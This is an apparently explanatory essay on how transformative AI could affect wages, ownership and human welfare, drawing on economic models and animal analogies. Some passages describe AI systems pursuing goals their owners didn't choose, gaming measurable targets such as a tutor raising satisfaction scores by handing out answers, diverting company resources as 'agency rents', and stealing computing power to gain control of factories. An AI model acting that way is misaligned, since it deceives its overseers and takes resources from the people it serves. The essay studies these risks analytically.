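In the story, software companies sell an assistant that helps managers make decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all their work, and related programs later replace engineers and even some chief executives. At first, most people do well, because goods get cheaper and workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that keep human staff can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close. Automated companies do more and more business with one another because they can make deals faster. Eventually, companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need.

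The companies no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have lost their commercial reason to keep people alive and well. Human directors still sit on the boards, but they can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down easily.

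In Korinek's terms, people lose their protections one at a time. Automation makes their labour inessential, and then owners lose effective control of their property. The machines also use the same land and water as people.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an earlier essay, tells three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. All three end the same way because companies in each face the same competitive pressure to produce more. On this view, making one company behave better achieves little if its competitors carry on as before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds competition between governments. Countries offer tax breaks to attract automated companies, which bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals, and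 countries that regulate these companies strictly lose them to others.

The story is least convincing about the owners. If each company's software did what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders could tell it to grow food when food became scarce. Competition wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Once output was many times what it is today, feeding everyone would take a small part of it, so a company that contributed would grow only slightly more slowly than one that didn't.

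The scenario therefore requires some cause besides competition. One possibility is that the software could pursue goals its owners didn't choose, which is a failure of *alignment*. In Critch and Russell's version, it learns its goals by imitating human executives and ends up with a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Another is that the owners might stop checking what the software does because checking slows it down. A board that reviews every large purchase will lose deals to a board that reviews none. Each board might prefer that they all slowed down, but any board that did so alone would fall behind.

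Critch and Russell support the story by comparing it to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or regulate. The comparison is good evidence that people struggle to restrain an industry they depend on, but much weaker evidence that an industry could run without people, because oil companies still have human owners and customers.

### The hollow economy

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a different danger, in which machines appear to work for people but much of what they produce is worthless. Checking an agent's work takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper as AI improves. Companies can therefore save money by using agents without checking their work, while others bear part of the risk. Some of that work will meet every measurable target and still fail at its purpose. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tutor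 earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers, so they learn less.

Catalini and colleagues define the resources lost in this way as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work. If people can verify 60% of it and alignment is 0.9, the loss is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 units. If people can verify only 20% and alignment falls to 0.7, the loss is 240 units.

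These losses reduce what is available for new capital. Suppose the economy produces 1,000 units, people consume 700, and 200 replace worn-out capital, leaving 100. The capital stock then grows by 60 if losses are 40, but shrinks by 140 if they are 240, even though GDP that year is the same in both cases.

Catalini and colleagues expect both s and τ to fall unless companies and governments act. As companies automate entry-level jobs, fewer people gain the experience they need to check an agent's work. Whenever the remaining experts correct a mistake, they produce training data that helps automate their own jobs. Companies could use AI to check AI, but systems with similar training tend to miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues call the end result a *hollow economy*, in which measured output is enormous but people have little real benefit or control.

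Korinek's machine-only economy could last indefinitely because its machines are good at their jobs. A hollow economy instead uses up its own capital while hidden faults accumulate, and Catalini and colleagues expect it to end in a sudden breakdown. They compare this to the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business whose pricing software systematically overvalued homes. But Zillow itself lost money, and companies will pay for checking when they bear the losses. The hollow economy is therefore a greater risk where the losses appear years later or fall on somebody else.

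Catalini and colleagues also consider the view that AI systems are humanity's successors. On that view, X isn't a loss, because the next generation consumes it, and human consumption could acceptably fall to zero if the machines benefited enough. The view fits Korinek's model better than their own. Electricity that keeps a machine running might conceivably benefit the machine, but it is hard to see how a faulty computer program or a bad lesson would benefit anyone.

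### Who would set it going?

Agents own nothing today, so a machine-only economy would probably have to begin with something people did or allowed. In the simplest case, an owner tells an AI system to reinvest all its profits in more AI, then stops supervising it. The very rich owners Korinek and Lockwood describe, who reinvest nearly everything, would have much the same effect. Owners could change their minds at any time, provided the system still obeyed them.

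Legislators could also let machines own property. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine this happening largely out of kindness. People befriend humanoid robots and begin to question whether owning them is right. Some countries give robots legal rights, and some ban the ownership of highly intelligent ones as slavery. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons who promise to give their earnings to charity, and they soon become the world's main producers and consumers. Solar panels become more profitable than crops and replace them on farmland, and most people starve. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, and the dates look far too early. But the story shows how people could give up the protection of owning everything without anyone intending harm.

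Machines could also gain control of resources without any change in the law. A human manager who knows more about a company than its shareholders do can divert some of its money to projects or perks they wouldn't have approved. Korinek expects that sufficiently intelligent machines could do something similar, and calls what they would gain *agency rents*. He sees large technology companies as an early version of this, because they accumulate wealth and spend heavily on improving themselves while their shareholders have very limited control. The comparison is loose, since humans still run these companies and shareholders can sell their shares.

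Machines could bypass owners altogether by stealing what they need. Computer viruses already steal computing power, but they run on computers that people build, power and repair. To support their own economy, machines would have to use stolen computing power to gain control of mines, factories and power stations. Police and armies would have an obvious reason to stop them. They would have much less reason to act against a machine that was slowly diverting a company's profits, because the company's human owners would still appear to own everything.

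## Would people still earn a living from work?

People could probably still find work if machines were better at everything, but the pay might not be enough to live on. The main reason to expect work is *comparative advantage*: someone who is worse than a machine at every task can still give up less by doing a particular task than the machine would. Pay could be too low mainly because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

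### Why employers hire the worse worker

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) makes the optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In one example, a certain amount of computing power can provide either a doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth only $200. Using the computing power for the appointment would forgo $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith adds that if AI raised average income to $10 million a year, people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

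The logic of comparative advantage is sound, but it is about who should do which task. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that it doesn't determine what anyone gets paid. Trade makes people better off than they would be without it, but they may still go hungry. About a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something.

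The outcome of Smith's example also changes if computing gets cheap. Suppose the computing power for an appointment costs $50 because nobody has a more valuable use for it. The patient then pays $50 for an AI appointment worth $1,000, a gain of $950. An appointment with the human doctor is worth only $200, so the patient would choose the AI even if the human worked for free.

Smith republished the post in 2026 with a clarification that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed. They depend on limits that apply to AI and not to people, such as a shortage of chips or legal restrictions on data centres.

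### What it costs to replace a person

If a person makes 1 unit of something in an hour and an hour of computing makes 50, a fiftieth of an hour of computing can replace an hour of the person's work. The person's hourly wage therefore can't exceed a fiftieth of the hourly price of renting computing.

| Rent for an hour of computing | Highest possible hourly wage |
|---|---|
| $1 | 2 cents |
| $50 | $1 |
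| $5,000 | $100 |

Comparative advantage helps by letting people choose the work in which machines outperform them least. If an hour of computing does 50 hours' worth of bookkeeping but only 10 hours' worth of gardening, a gardener can earn up to five times as much as a bookkeeper. But if computing rents for $1 an hour, the gardener still earns at most 10 cents an hour.

Restrepo (2025) proves a general version of this rule in *We Won't be Missed*, for an economy in which AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. In the long run, nobody in that economy earns more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them at the task where replacing them takes the most computing.

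The disagreement is largely about how scarce computing will remain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of chips to match a human brain at $15,000, which comes to 34 cents an hour over five years of continuous use, before electricity. Even their less favourable figure of $150,000 comes to $3.42 an hour. Rents for computing could be far higher during a shortage, but high rents would give companies a strong reason to build more chips.

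High wages would therefore last only if something kept companies from catching up with demand. Smith suggests that the cost of building chip factories, which has doubled about every four years, might do this. That makes a long shortage plausible, but not a permanent one.

Smith also argues that computing can never become too plentiful for comparative advantage to work, because as AI makes society richer, people find ever more valuable uses for computing and give up more by using it on lesser tasks. In Restrepo's basic model, however, once AI does all the essential work, each extra unit of computing adds the same amount of output, so its price settles at a fixed level. The price can keep rising if science makes computing more productive in every use, and wages then rise with it. Better algorithms can push wages down by reducing the computing needed to replace a worker.

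A wage of 2 cents an hour isn't necessarily a disaster, because prices may fall too. If an hour of computing costs $1 and makes 50 units, competition will push the price of a unit towards 2 cents, so an hour's pay will still buy as much as the person could make by hand in that hour. As the economist David Friedman puts it, a job that pays half as much is no problem if everything costs a quarter of what it did. But some necessities may not get cheaper. If bread stays at $2 a loaf because wheat and machines need the same land, someone earning 2 cents an hour has to work 100 hours to buy a loaf.

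### A tiny share of a huge economy

Restrepo's model also shows how labour could become almost irrelevant to the economy without any fall in pay. Suppose 100 units of computing could replace all human workers. If the economy also has 100 units of computing, people earn half of total income. If it has 9,900 units, they earn 1%. Total wages are the same in both cases, but the economy is 50 times as large in the second. Hardly anything would change in Restrepo's future if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

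Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before there was any computing. A group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that were more than they earn outside, moving them would raise total output. But competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available resources, so the workers must earn at least what they would produce in the zone.

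This result applies to total wages, so some workers can still lose badly. It also compares the future with an economy that has no computing, so wages could rise far above the level in that economy and then fall back to it. The argument assumes that workers are the only scarce thing the zone needs.

### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* how wages could rise for years and then collapse. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, and one unit of capital does as much as one worker on any task that machines can do. Automating another task raises output, which pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down.

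Their formula gives these wages for one unit of labour, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 units of capital | Wage with 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With 10 units of capital, wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. With 100 units, they don't peak until about 90%, because machines are plentiful but people still have to do the remaining tasks. But once machines can do everything, an extra worker adds only as much as an extra machine, and the wage is 1 in both cases.

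Korinek and Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. With their figures for saving and returns, if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages eventually grow by 2% a year. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point. If the share shrinks by 9% a year, wages grow by 18% a year. At 15%, they grow by only 6% a year, and above 18% they collapse to what a machine earns.

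Wages can keep growing in the long run only if there are always some tasks that machines can't do. If AI eventually does everything, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines have taken over the last task. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a third simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce.

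Individual workers' earnings could be less stable than average earnings. Restrepo finds that if computing is the main constraint, people lose one task at a time and gradually move to others. If the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can suddenly wipe out a skill's value, while workers whose tasks AI still can't do earn a large premium.

### When average wages have to rise

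Previous waves of automation did not make workers poorer on average. Caselli and Manning (2017) show in *Robot Arithmetic* that under certain conditions new technology has to raise the average wage. Herbert Simon published a simple version of the argument in 1965, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains. There is a single good, which people can either consume or use as capital. Competition makes the cost of producing one unit equal its price, which is 1:

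w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Here w is the wage, r the interest rate, and a and b are the labour and capital needed to make one unit. Suppose a unit takes 0.5 hours of work and 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 5%. The wage is then 1.16. If a new method cuts the work to 0.1 hours but raises the capital to 0.7 units, the wage rises to 2.65 even though each unit takes a fifth as much labour, because firms compete for workers until the saving is gone.

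That depends on the interest rate. If a rush to buy machines pushed it up to 28%, the wage would be 1.04, lower than before the invention. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason for new technology to raise interest rates in the long run, but very rapid growth might, because people would have to save a great deal to pay for the machines. In a comment on Digitopoly's article, the economist Ben Moll says the result no longer holds in a project with Restrepo and Lukasz Rachel that makes capital harder to supply.

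Caselli and Manning's full version allows for many goods and many types of worker. The average wage must rise if four conditions hold:

1. Doubling all inputs doubles output.
2. Markets are competitive.
3. The interest rate stays constant.
4. Machines and other capital goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

Most data support the fourth condition. Even if it fails, at least one type of worker must gain, though that group could be small. Some people might find no demand for their work at any wage.

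The intuition, according to slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, is that workers receive the gains from a new technology because labour is the only input whose supply is fixed in the long run. Companies can always build more machines, which keeps the return on machines down.

This also suggests two ways AI could break the pattern. One is a different fixed factor. If robots needed a particular rare earth, for example, the benefits might go to whoever owned the mines. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of ordinary, gradual automation, wages rise forever without a fixed factor. Adding one that earns 10% of income makes wages peak after about ten years, even though there are always tasks left for people.

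The other is robots that can do everything people can, so labour would no longer be scarce. In Caselli and Manning's model, wages and prices then both fall to zero. They call this "total abundance" and acknowledge that their model isn't suited to describing how an economy would get there.

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that rich countries are still at a stage where automation helps workers. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output so much. They also find that more automation would raise average wages in all 12 countries they studied.

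This would put those countries on the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve, but the estimate is fragile. It uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so it depends on the units used for capital. With the paper's US figures, measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would reverse the conclusion. The method also assumes competitive markets. If powerful companies caused the fall in the labour share by holding down pay, that fall would have hurt workers.

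### Ricardo's horses

The economist David Ricardo worried about this two centuries ago. In a chapter on machinery in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he imagines a farmer who employs 100 men and finds that the food given to 50 of them could instead feed horses that would produce more. The farmer gains by switching to horses, but the 50 men lose their jobs. They might find work in factories or as servants, but only if the farm's income grows enough to support them as well as the horses.

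Nassau Senior gave a numerical example of a similar case in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830). In it, twenty men grow enough food for themselves and six others, who make things for the farmer. Five horses eat as much as eight men and do the work of ten. If the horses replace eight men, they and the remaining twelve men do the work of 22 and grow enough food for about 28. The horses and farmhands eat as much as 20 men, which leaves enough food for eight people to make things for the farmer instead of six. The farmer is better off, but the farm now supports 20 people instead of 26.

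Ricardo thought that both working animals and ordinary machines could harm workers. Senior accepted this only for working animals, because they consume what workers would otherwise have consumed. AI resembles working animals more than ordinary machines in this respect, because the solar panels that power it can take up farmland.

Friedman explains that many people couldn't ignore the machines and go back to growing their own food, because they would have to outbid the machines' owners for land and materials. If a person working by hand can grow $3,000 worth of food a year on an acre, and a company with machines can make $10,000 from it, the rent will rise towards $10,000. Someone who owns the acre can farm it or live very well on the rent, but someone who owns only their labour can't afford to rent it.

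Restrepo acknowledges that his zone without AI fails for the same reason, but he expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, wages and rents combined would still rise, though the gain could go to landowners rather than tenants.

Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery, partly because investors would then take their money abroad, and it would employ nobody at home. He argued that money invested in machines at home would always create some jobs, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". Transformative AI would be able to run machinery without people, so investment at home would no longer be certain to create jobs.

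### Work that people want from people

Ricardo argued that workers do better when the rich spend their money on servants instead of carriages and fine furniture. People in an automated economy might likewise spend money on some things precisely because a person provides them. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, but fans still watch people play. Sport, live music and companionship are other likely examples.

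This demand could be a very small part of the economy and still support everyone. If total income were 100 times what it is now and people spent 1% of it on one another's work, workers would earn as much as today's national income. That is nearly twice what US workers earn now, since their share of income is about 53%. But people would have to receive that income and spend it, instead of reinvesting it in more machines. Workers would also need affordable housing and food. And the work might be spread very unevenly, as it is in chess, which millions of people play but very few make a living from.

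Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a preference for human work would hold back automation much. Restrepo is also sceptical, and imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available. Some people would still prefer a human, but perhaps not many. Restrepo thinks enough computing can make up for a missing "human touch" in any job. If so, the cost of that computing limits wages in these jobs too. Many of them could survive because they aren't worth automating, but they would offer stable pay at best while the rest of the economy grew.

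Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society might reserve for people. They suggest that even these might not last. If AI judges were clearly fairer, it would be hard to justify letting humans judge defendants, and a good enough robot priest might be impossible to tell from a human.

If society reserved enough work for people, wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the limit on automation that maximises wage growth reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have without the limit. People would then be enormously tempted to lift it.

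How much people would spend on human work is very hard to predict. Today's spending is a poor guide because, for most services, no machine has ever done the job as well as a person.

### Young workers in 2026

If AI is starting to replace people, the first signs might appear among young workers, who often do the simpler office tasks. The evidence so far is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, 2026) found no discernible fall in the total number employed.

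Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was at least partly responsible.

Better data could show how much AI has affected workers so far, but not what will happen once machines can do nearly everything, because today's AI mostly takes over parts of jobs. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives the example of radiologists, who still talk to patients and decide whether an abnormality needs treatment, even though software can now read chest X-rays better than they can.

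A strong job market therefore doesn't rule out a later collapse in wages. In Korinek and Suh's model with 100 units of capital, workers earn 30 times their original wage when machines can do 90% of tasks, but lose the entire gain when machines can do the rest. Worse job prospects for young workers wouldn't prove that a collapse is coming, since people who lose one kind of task may move to another that pays better.

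## How have other species fared while humans drove growth?

Wild animals have mostly become scarcer as the human economy has grown, while the animals that people wanted to eat, work or keep as pets have multiplied. Animals are the only known example of beings living alongside an economy that others run. If machines ever run the economy, people could be in a similar position, so writers on AI often compare humanity's prospects to those of apes, horses or ants.

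### Mammals by weight

Animals as different as mice and whales can be added up by weight. A team at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel has estimated the total weight of each kind of mammal. The figures below for livestock and wild mammals come from the institute, and those for people and dogs come from Scientific American.

| Mammals | Total weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
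| People | 390 |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 |
| Dogs | 21 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |

In 1850, wild mammals weighed about as much as people and domestic animals combined, as Daily Maverick (2025) reports from a later Weizmann study. By 2020, their share of the total was about 5%, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025). Much of that change came from the growing numbers of people and cattle, but the total weight of wild mammals also fell. On land it fell from about 50 million tonnes to about 20 million. At sea it fell by about 70%, which implies a starting weight of roughly 130 million tonnes. About three-quarters of the loss by weight since 1850 was therefore in the ocean, where the main cause was whaling and there was little demand for space to farm or build.

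These estimates are rough. For land species with no historical records, the researchers assumed that nothing had changed since 1850, so the true fall may well be larger. Other scientists think the present figure is too low. They used local population densities to estimate that 158 species of wild land mammal alone weigh 55 million tonnes. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answer that this method implies far more animals than experts believe exist, and that only ten species make up about 85% of the weight. Even twice 55 million tonnes would be less than a fifth of the weight of livestock.

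Wild land mammals began to decline long before economic growth was noticeable. According to Our World in Data, their total weight fell from around 120 million tonnes about 100,000 years ago to 90 million by 10,000 years ago, before most people farmed. Mammoths and many other large animals died out as people spread across the continents, when the world probably had fewer than 5 million people. A changing climate may have contributed, but the extinctions closely followed the arrival of humans.

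Growth then made the losses much worse. On these figures, the total weight of wild land mammals fell by a quarter over 90,000 years, by another 44% in the ten thousand or so years up to 1850, and by 60% of what remained in the next 170 years. The early extinctions are still a warning against watching only GDP, because a few million hunters with better weapons and teamwork did enormous damage while their economy was barely growing.

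### Monkeys and apes

Other primates, humanity's closest relatives, haven't done well. *Impending extinction crisis of the world's primates* (2017) reviewed 504 species and found that about 60% were at risk of extinction and about 75% had shrinking populations. More recently, Re:wild's *The world’s 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025* listed 466 of 721 primates (64%) as at risk, based on the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List. The second count includes subspecies, so the higher percentage doesn't by itself show that things got worse. All the great apes are at risk, as are 95% of Madagascar's lemurs.

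Nobody took a reliable census of the great apes a century ago, so their long-run decline is hard to measure, but there are good recent figures. Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026) reports that an Indonesian survey from 2021 to 2023 put the number of Sumatran orangutans at 11,694. That is nearly 20% fewer than in the previous survey, even though forest loss had slowed. The survey found only 716 Tapanuli orangutans, a species that scientists first described in 2017.

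A single disaster can kill a significant share of a population that small. Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026) reports that a cyclone in late 2025 set off tens of thousands of landslides in the Tapanuli orangutans' main habitat and killed an estimated 58 of them. That is about 8% of the number in the survey. Researchers had just confirmed a second group some 32 kilometres away, so the total may be slightly higher than the survey's count.

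The 2017 review attributes primate declines mainly to market demand. People clear forest for large farms, cattle, timber, mines, dams and roads, and they hunt primates for meat and catch them to sell as pets. Large companies aren't always the main cause of forest loss. In Tapanuli orangutan habitat, small farms and logging account for about 70% of direct forest loss, although a gold mine and a hydropower plant are also encroaching on the habitat.

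Hardly any of this harm came from hostility. Most primates lost out because people wanted the land they lived on. A farmer who clears a hillside for a field would clear it even if no orangutans lived there. Whalers killed most of the missing whales deliberately, but they did it for oil and meat they could sell. People came closest to hostility when they killed animals that ate crops or livestock. They wiped out Britain's wolves this way, mainly to protect their sheep.

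This supports one part of the production web story in the fifth section, in which companies use up farmland and water without wishing anyone harm. It also suggests that an economy can endanger a species without needing its habitat, since whaling threatened whales even though people had little other use for the ocean.

### What restraint has achieved

People have also made sacrifices to protect animals, sometimes with great success. In 1981 only 242 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga Mountains of central Africa, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). There were 480 by 2010 and 604 by the next census. A second population in Uganda brought the world total to 1,063, and early results from a new census show a further increase, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation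 efforts* (2026).

A Ugandan official partly credits tourism for the gorillas' recovery. Visitors pay to see the gorillas, and people who live nearby get a share of the money, which gives them a reason to tolerate the animals. The gorillas are protected partly because they bring in money, but they don't understand this arrangement and couldn't negotiate a new one if tourists stopped coming. Human diseases, fighting in eastern Congo and a changing climate could still undo the recovery.

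Grauer's gorilla, a close relative of the mountain gorilla in eastern Congo, has declined substantially over the past two decades. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* contrasts the two as evidence of what sustained effort can do. The comparison is imperfect because Grauer's gorillas live in a region with a great deal of armed conflict. The conflict also limits what human restraint can achieve, since rangers can do little to protect gorillas during a war.

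Whales are the other big success. In 1986 the International Whaling Commission suspended the industrial hunting of great whales, and the total weight of sea mammals began to recover. Only about 2% of sea mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, so the ban came in time for nearly all of them, but by then most of the animals were dead. Counting only surviving species would miss most of the harm whaling did, and a forecast that covers only whether humanity survives AI could miss just as much.

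Monitored wildlife populations in Africa have declined by an average of 80% since 1970, according to Mongabay's *Africa’s monitored wildlife populations declined 80% since 1970, new report says* (2026), though some have recovered where people have kept up conservation for decades. The 80% is the average decline across populations, not the share of Africa's wild animals that has been lost. For example, if a herd of 1,000 holds steady and a herd of 10 falls to 1, the average decline is 45%, but the total number of animals falls by less than 1%.

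Being useful to people doesn't guarantee a species legal protection. Laboratories use long-tailed macaques in medical research, so part of the species' value to people comes from procedures that can harm it. Its population has declined by at least 50% over 30 years, and the IUCN has listed it as endangered since 2022. Mongabay's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026) reports that the US Fish and Wildlife Service has twice declined to consider protecting the species under the Endangered Species Act.

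### Horses and engines

Unlike apes, horses had a role in the human economy, which they later lost. The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that the role of human workers would shrink the way the role of horses in farming did after tractors arrived, first gradually and then almost completely.

In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark describes how engines displaced working horses in England. Steam engines and railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but the number of working horses kept rising until it peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, because trains brought more goods into towns and horses were needed to haul them from the station. The internal combustion engine could make these short trips too, and by 1924 there were fewer than 2 million working horses. On American farms, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million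 in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960.

Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Suppose a horse costs $10 a day to keep and does haulage worth $16. If a lorry can do the same work for $6, nobody will pay more than $6 for the horse's day, and the owner loses $4 a day by keeping it. The previous section described the same ceiling on human wages.

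The timing also fits Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages climb while machines take over the easier tasks, then collapse once machines can do the rest. In 1895, an economist could have concluded from about 70 years of railway data that engines were good for horses.

Clark wanted to explain why people had escaped this fate. Even unskilled workers earned far more after the Industrial Revolution, because machines were slow to match people at manual work and at providing company. This explains the past well, but we can infer little from it about machines that can match people at both.

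What happened to horses after machines replaced them is a poor guide to what would happen to people. Owners bred fewer foals and sent many of the older horses to slaughter, because they cost more to keep than they earned. A person whose work is worth less than food and rent may still have savings, a pension or a family. Horses also survived in smaller numbers because people liked them, and Americans still keep several million, mainly for riding, sport and company.

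### Livestock, pets and gerbils

By total weight, cattle are the most successful mammals on Earth. Together they weigh 420 million tonnes, more than all humans, because people want beef and milk and have devoted a vast amount of land to producing them.

Growth does not seem to have been good for cattle. People decide what cattle eat, whether they breed and when they die. Farmers usually slaughter beef cattle before they are three years old, though the animals can live to about 20. Some cattle have decent lives, but many pigs and chickens in intensive farms have very bad ones. People keep more of the animals they want more, but how those animals live depends on what people want them for. The thousand or so mountain gorillas may be living better than most of the world's billion or so pigs. A future with many more humans in it could therefore still be a terrible one.

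Pets have fared better. Dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined. There are hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps a few hundred thousand wolves, so the wolves that began living with people have left far more descendants than those that didn't. Many owners spend heavily on their dogs and grieve when they die. But owners decide whether their dogs breed, and breeders have produced some breeds with faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe. Many dogs have no owner and live on what they find in the street.

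In a 2008 book, Friedman supposed that AI would reach human level in about thirty years and that computers would keep doubling in power every year or two. Ten years after AI reached that level, computers would be something like 100 times as smart as people. People would be like chimpanzees or gerbils by comparison, and he wrote that we "had better hope that our new masters like pets". He calls this the gerbil problem.

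Doubling every 18 months for ten years does give computers about 100 times the power, but it is much less clear that this would make them 100 times as intelligent, or what that would even mean. Friedman also argues that language models may get faster without getting smarter, because they learn from human writing and there is no superhuman writing to train them on. This argument is weaker than it looks, because models can also learn by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics. He also doesn't know whether advanced software would have purposes of its own or remain a tool. If it remains a tool, the gerbil problem doesn't arise, although people could still lose their wages.

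Hoping to be kept as pets is a poor plan for humans, even if AI systems have purposes and like company. People have made pets of a tiny fraction of the world's species, largely choosing animals that were cute, friendly or easy to keep, and they bred some of those into more convenient forms.

### Would machines trade with us?

People who doubt that powerful AI would bother to trade with humans sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do plenty of useful work that we couldn't take by force, such as clearing out pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings and mending cracks. The usual explanation for the lack of trade, that ants have nothing we want that we couldn't simply take, is therefore wrong on Grace's account.

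She estimates that hiring a colony of a million ants would cost about $5 a day. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so the colony needs 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar, and the extra $2 is to tempt them away from finding their own. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than 50 grams. So the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, even though this is one of the jobs where ants have the smallest advantage over people. The same $5 would buy less than nine minutes of work from a human cleaner at $35 an hour.

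In Grace's view, the real obstacle is communication. People have no way to explain a job to ants or to offer them payment for it, and ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a very simple deal would help both sides. If the ants in a kitchen understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, they would live and the householder would save money on poison. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them.

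Grace's case that ants' work could be worth more than their upkeep is convincing, at least as a rough calculation. It is less clear that communication is the only obstacle. An ant that understood the word "pipe" would still have to plan the job, which ants don't seem able to do. Farmers have used ants to control pests since about AD 400, as she mentions, without any agreement with them. Dogs are a harder case for her argument. They understand many instructions and do valuable work, such as herding sheep and finding drugs, but people own them instead of hiring them. When one side is much stronger, being able to communicate may only make it easier for that side to give orders.

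Threatening ants would also be cheaper than paying them. If poison costs $20, a householder might gladly pay ants $1 to leave. But ants that could understand this offer could also understand a threat to poison them, and if they believed it, the householder wouldn't have to pay anything.

Grace's most important concession is that ants can do things people can't, while at some point people will probably no longer be able to do anything AI can't. We would then have less to offer AI than ants could offer us if they could talk. Comparative advantage would still give people something to sell, but at a price no higher than the cost of having a machine do the same work.

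She replies that AI might become very powerful well before it can do everything people do, which would leave people with niche uses for a while. This seems quite plausible, given how uneven AI's abilities are today, but it would only delay the problem. She also replies that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, saving the stronger side the trouble of removing it. That offer is worth something only as long as removing people would be troublesome, and it could work only once, because people who had moved off the land would have nothing left to bargain with.

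Trade for mutual profit therefore looks like a weak protection for people in the long run. It may protect them well during a transition, when they can still do things that machines need and might use that bargaining position to settle what happens afterwards.

### How far the comparisons go

None of these animals owned anything. An orangutan's forest legally belonged to a government or a company, which could sell the timber. People today own practically all land and machinery. In Korinek's model, that ownership can keep them alive even if their wages collapse, as long as the stronger party respects their property.

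Animals cannot vote, so every law that protects them exists because enough people wanted it, and they could not object when the US declined to consider the macaques. People can vote, strike and change the law before they lose the power to do so. What happened to horses is therefore a misleading guide to what would happen to unemployed humans in a democracy, at least while governments still depend on voters.

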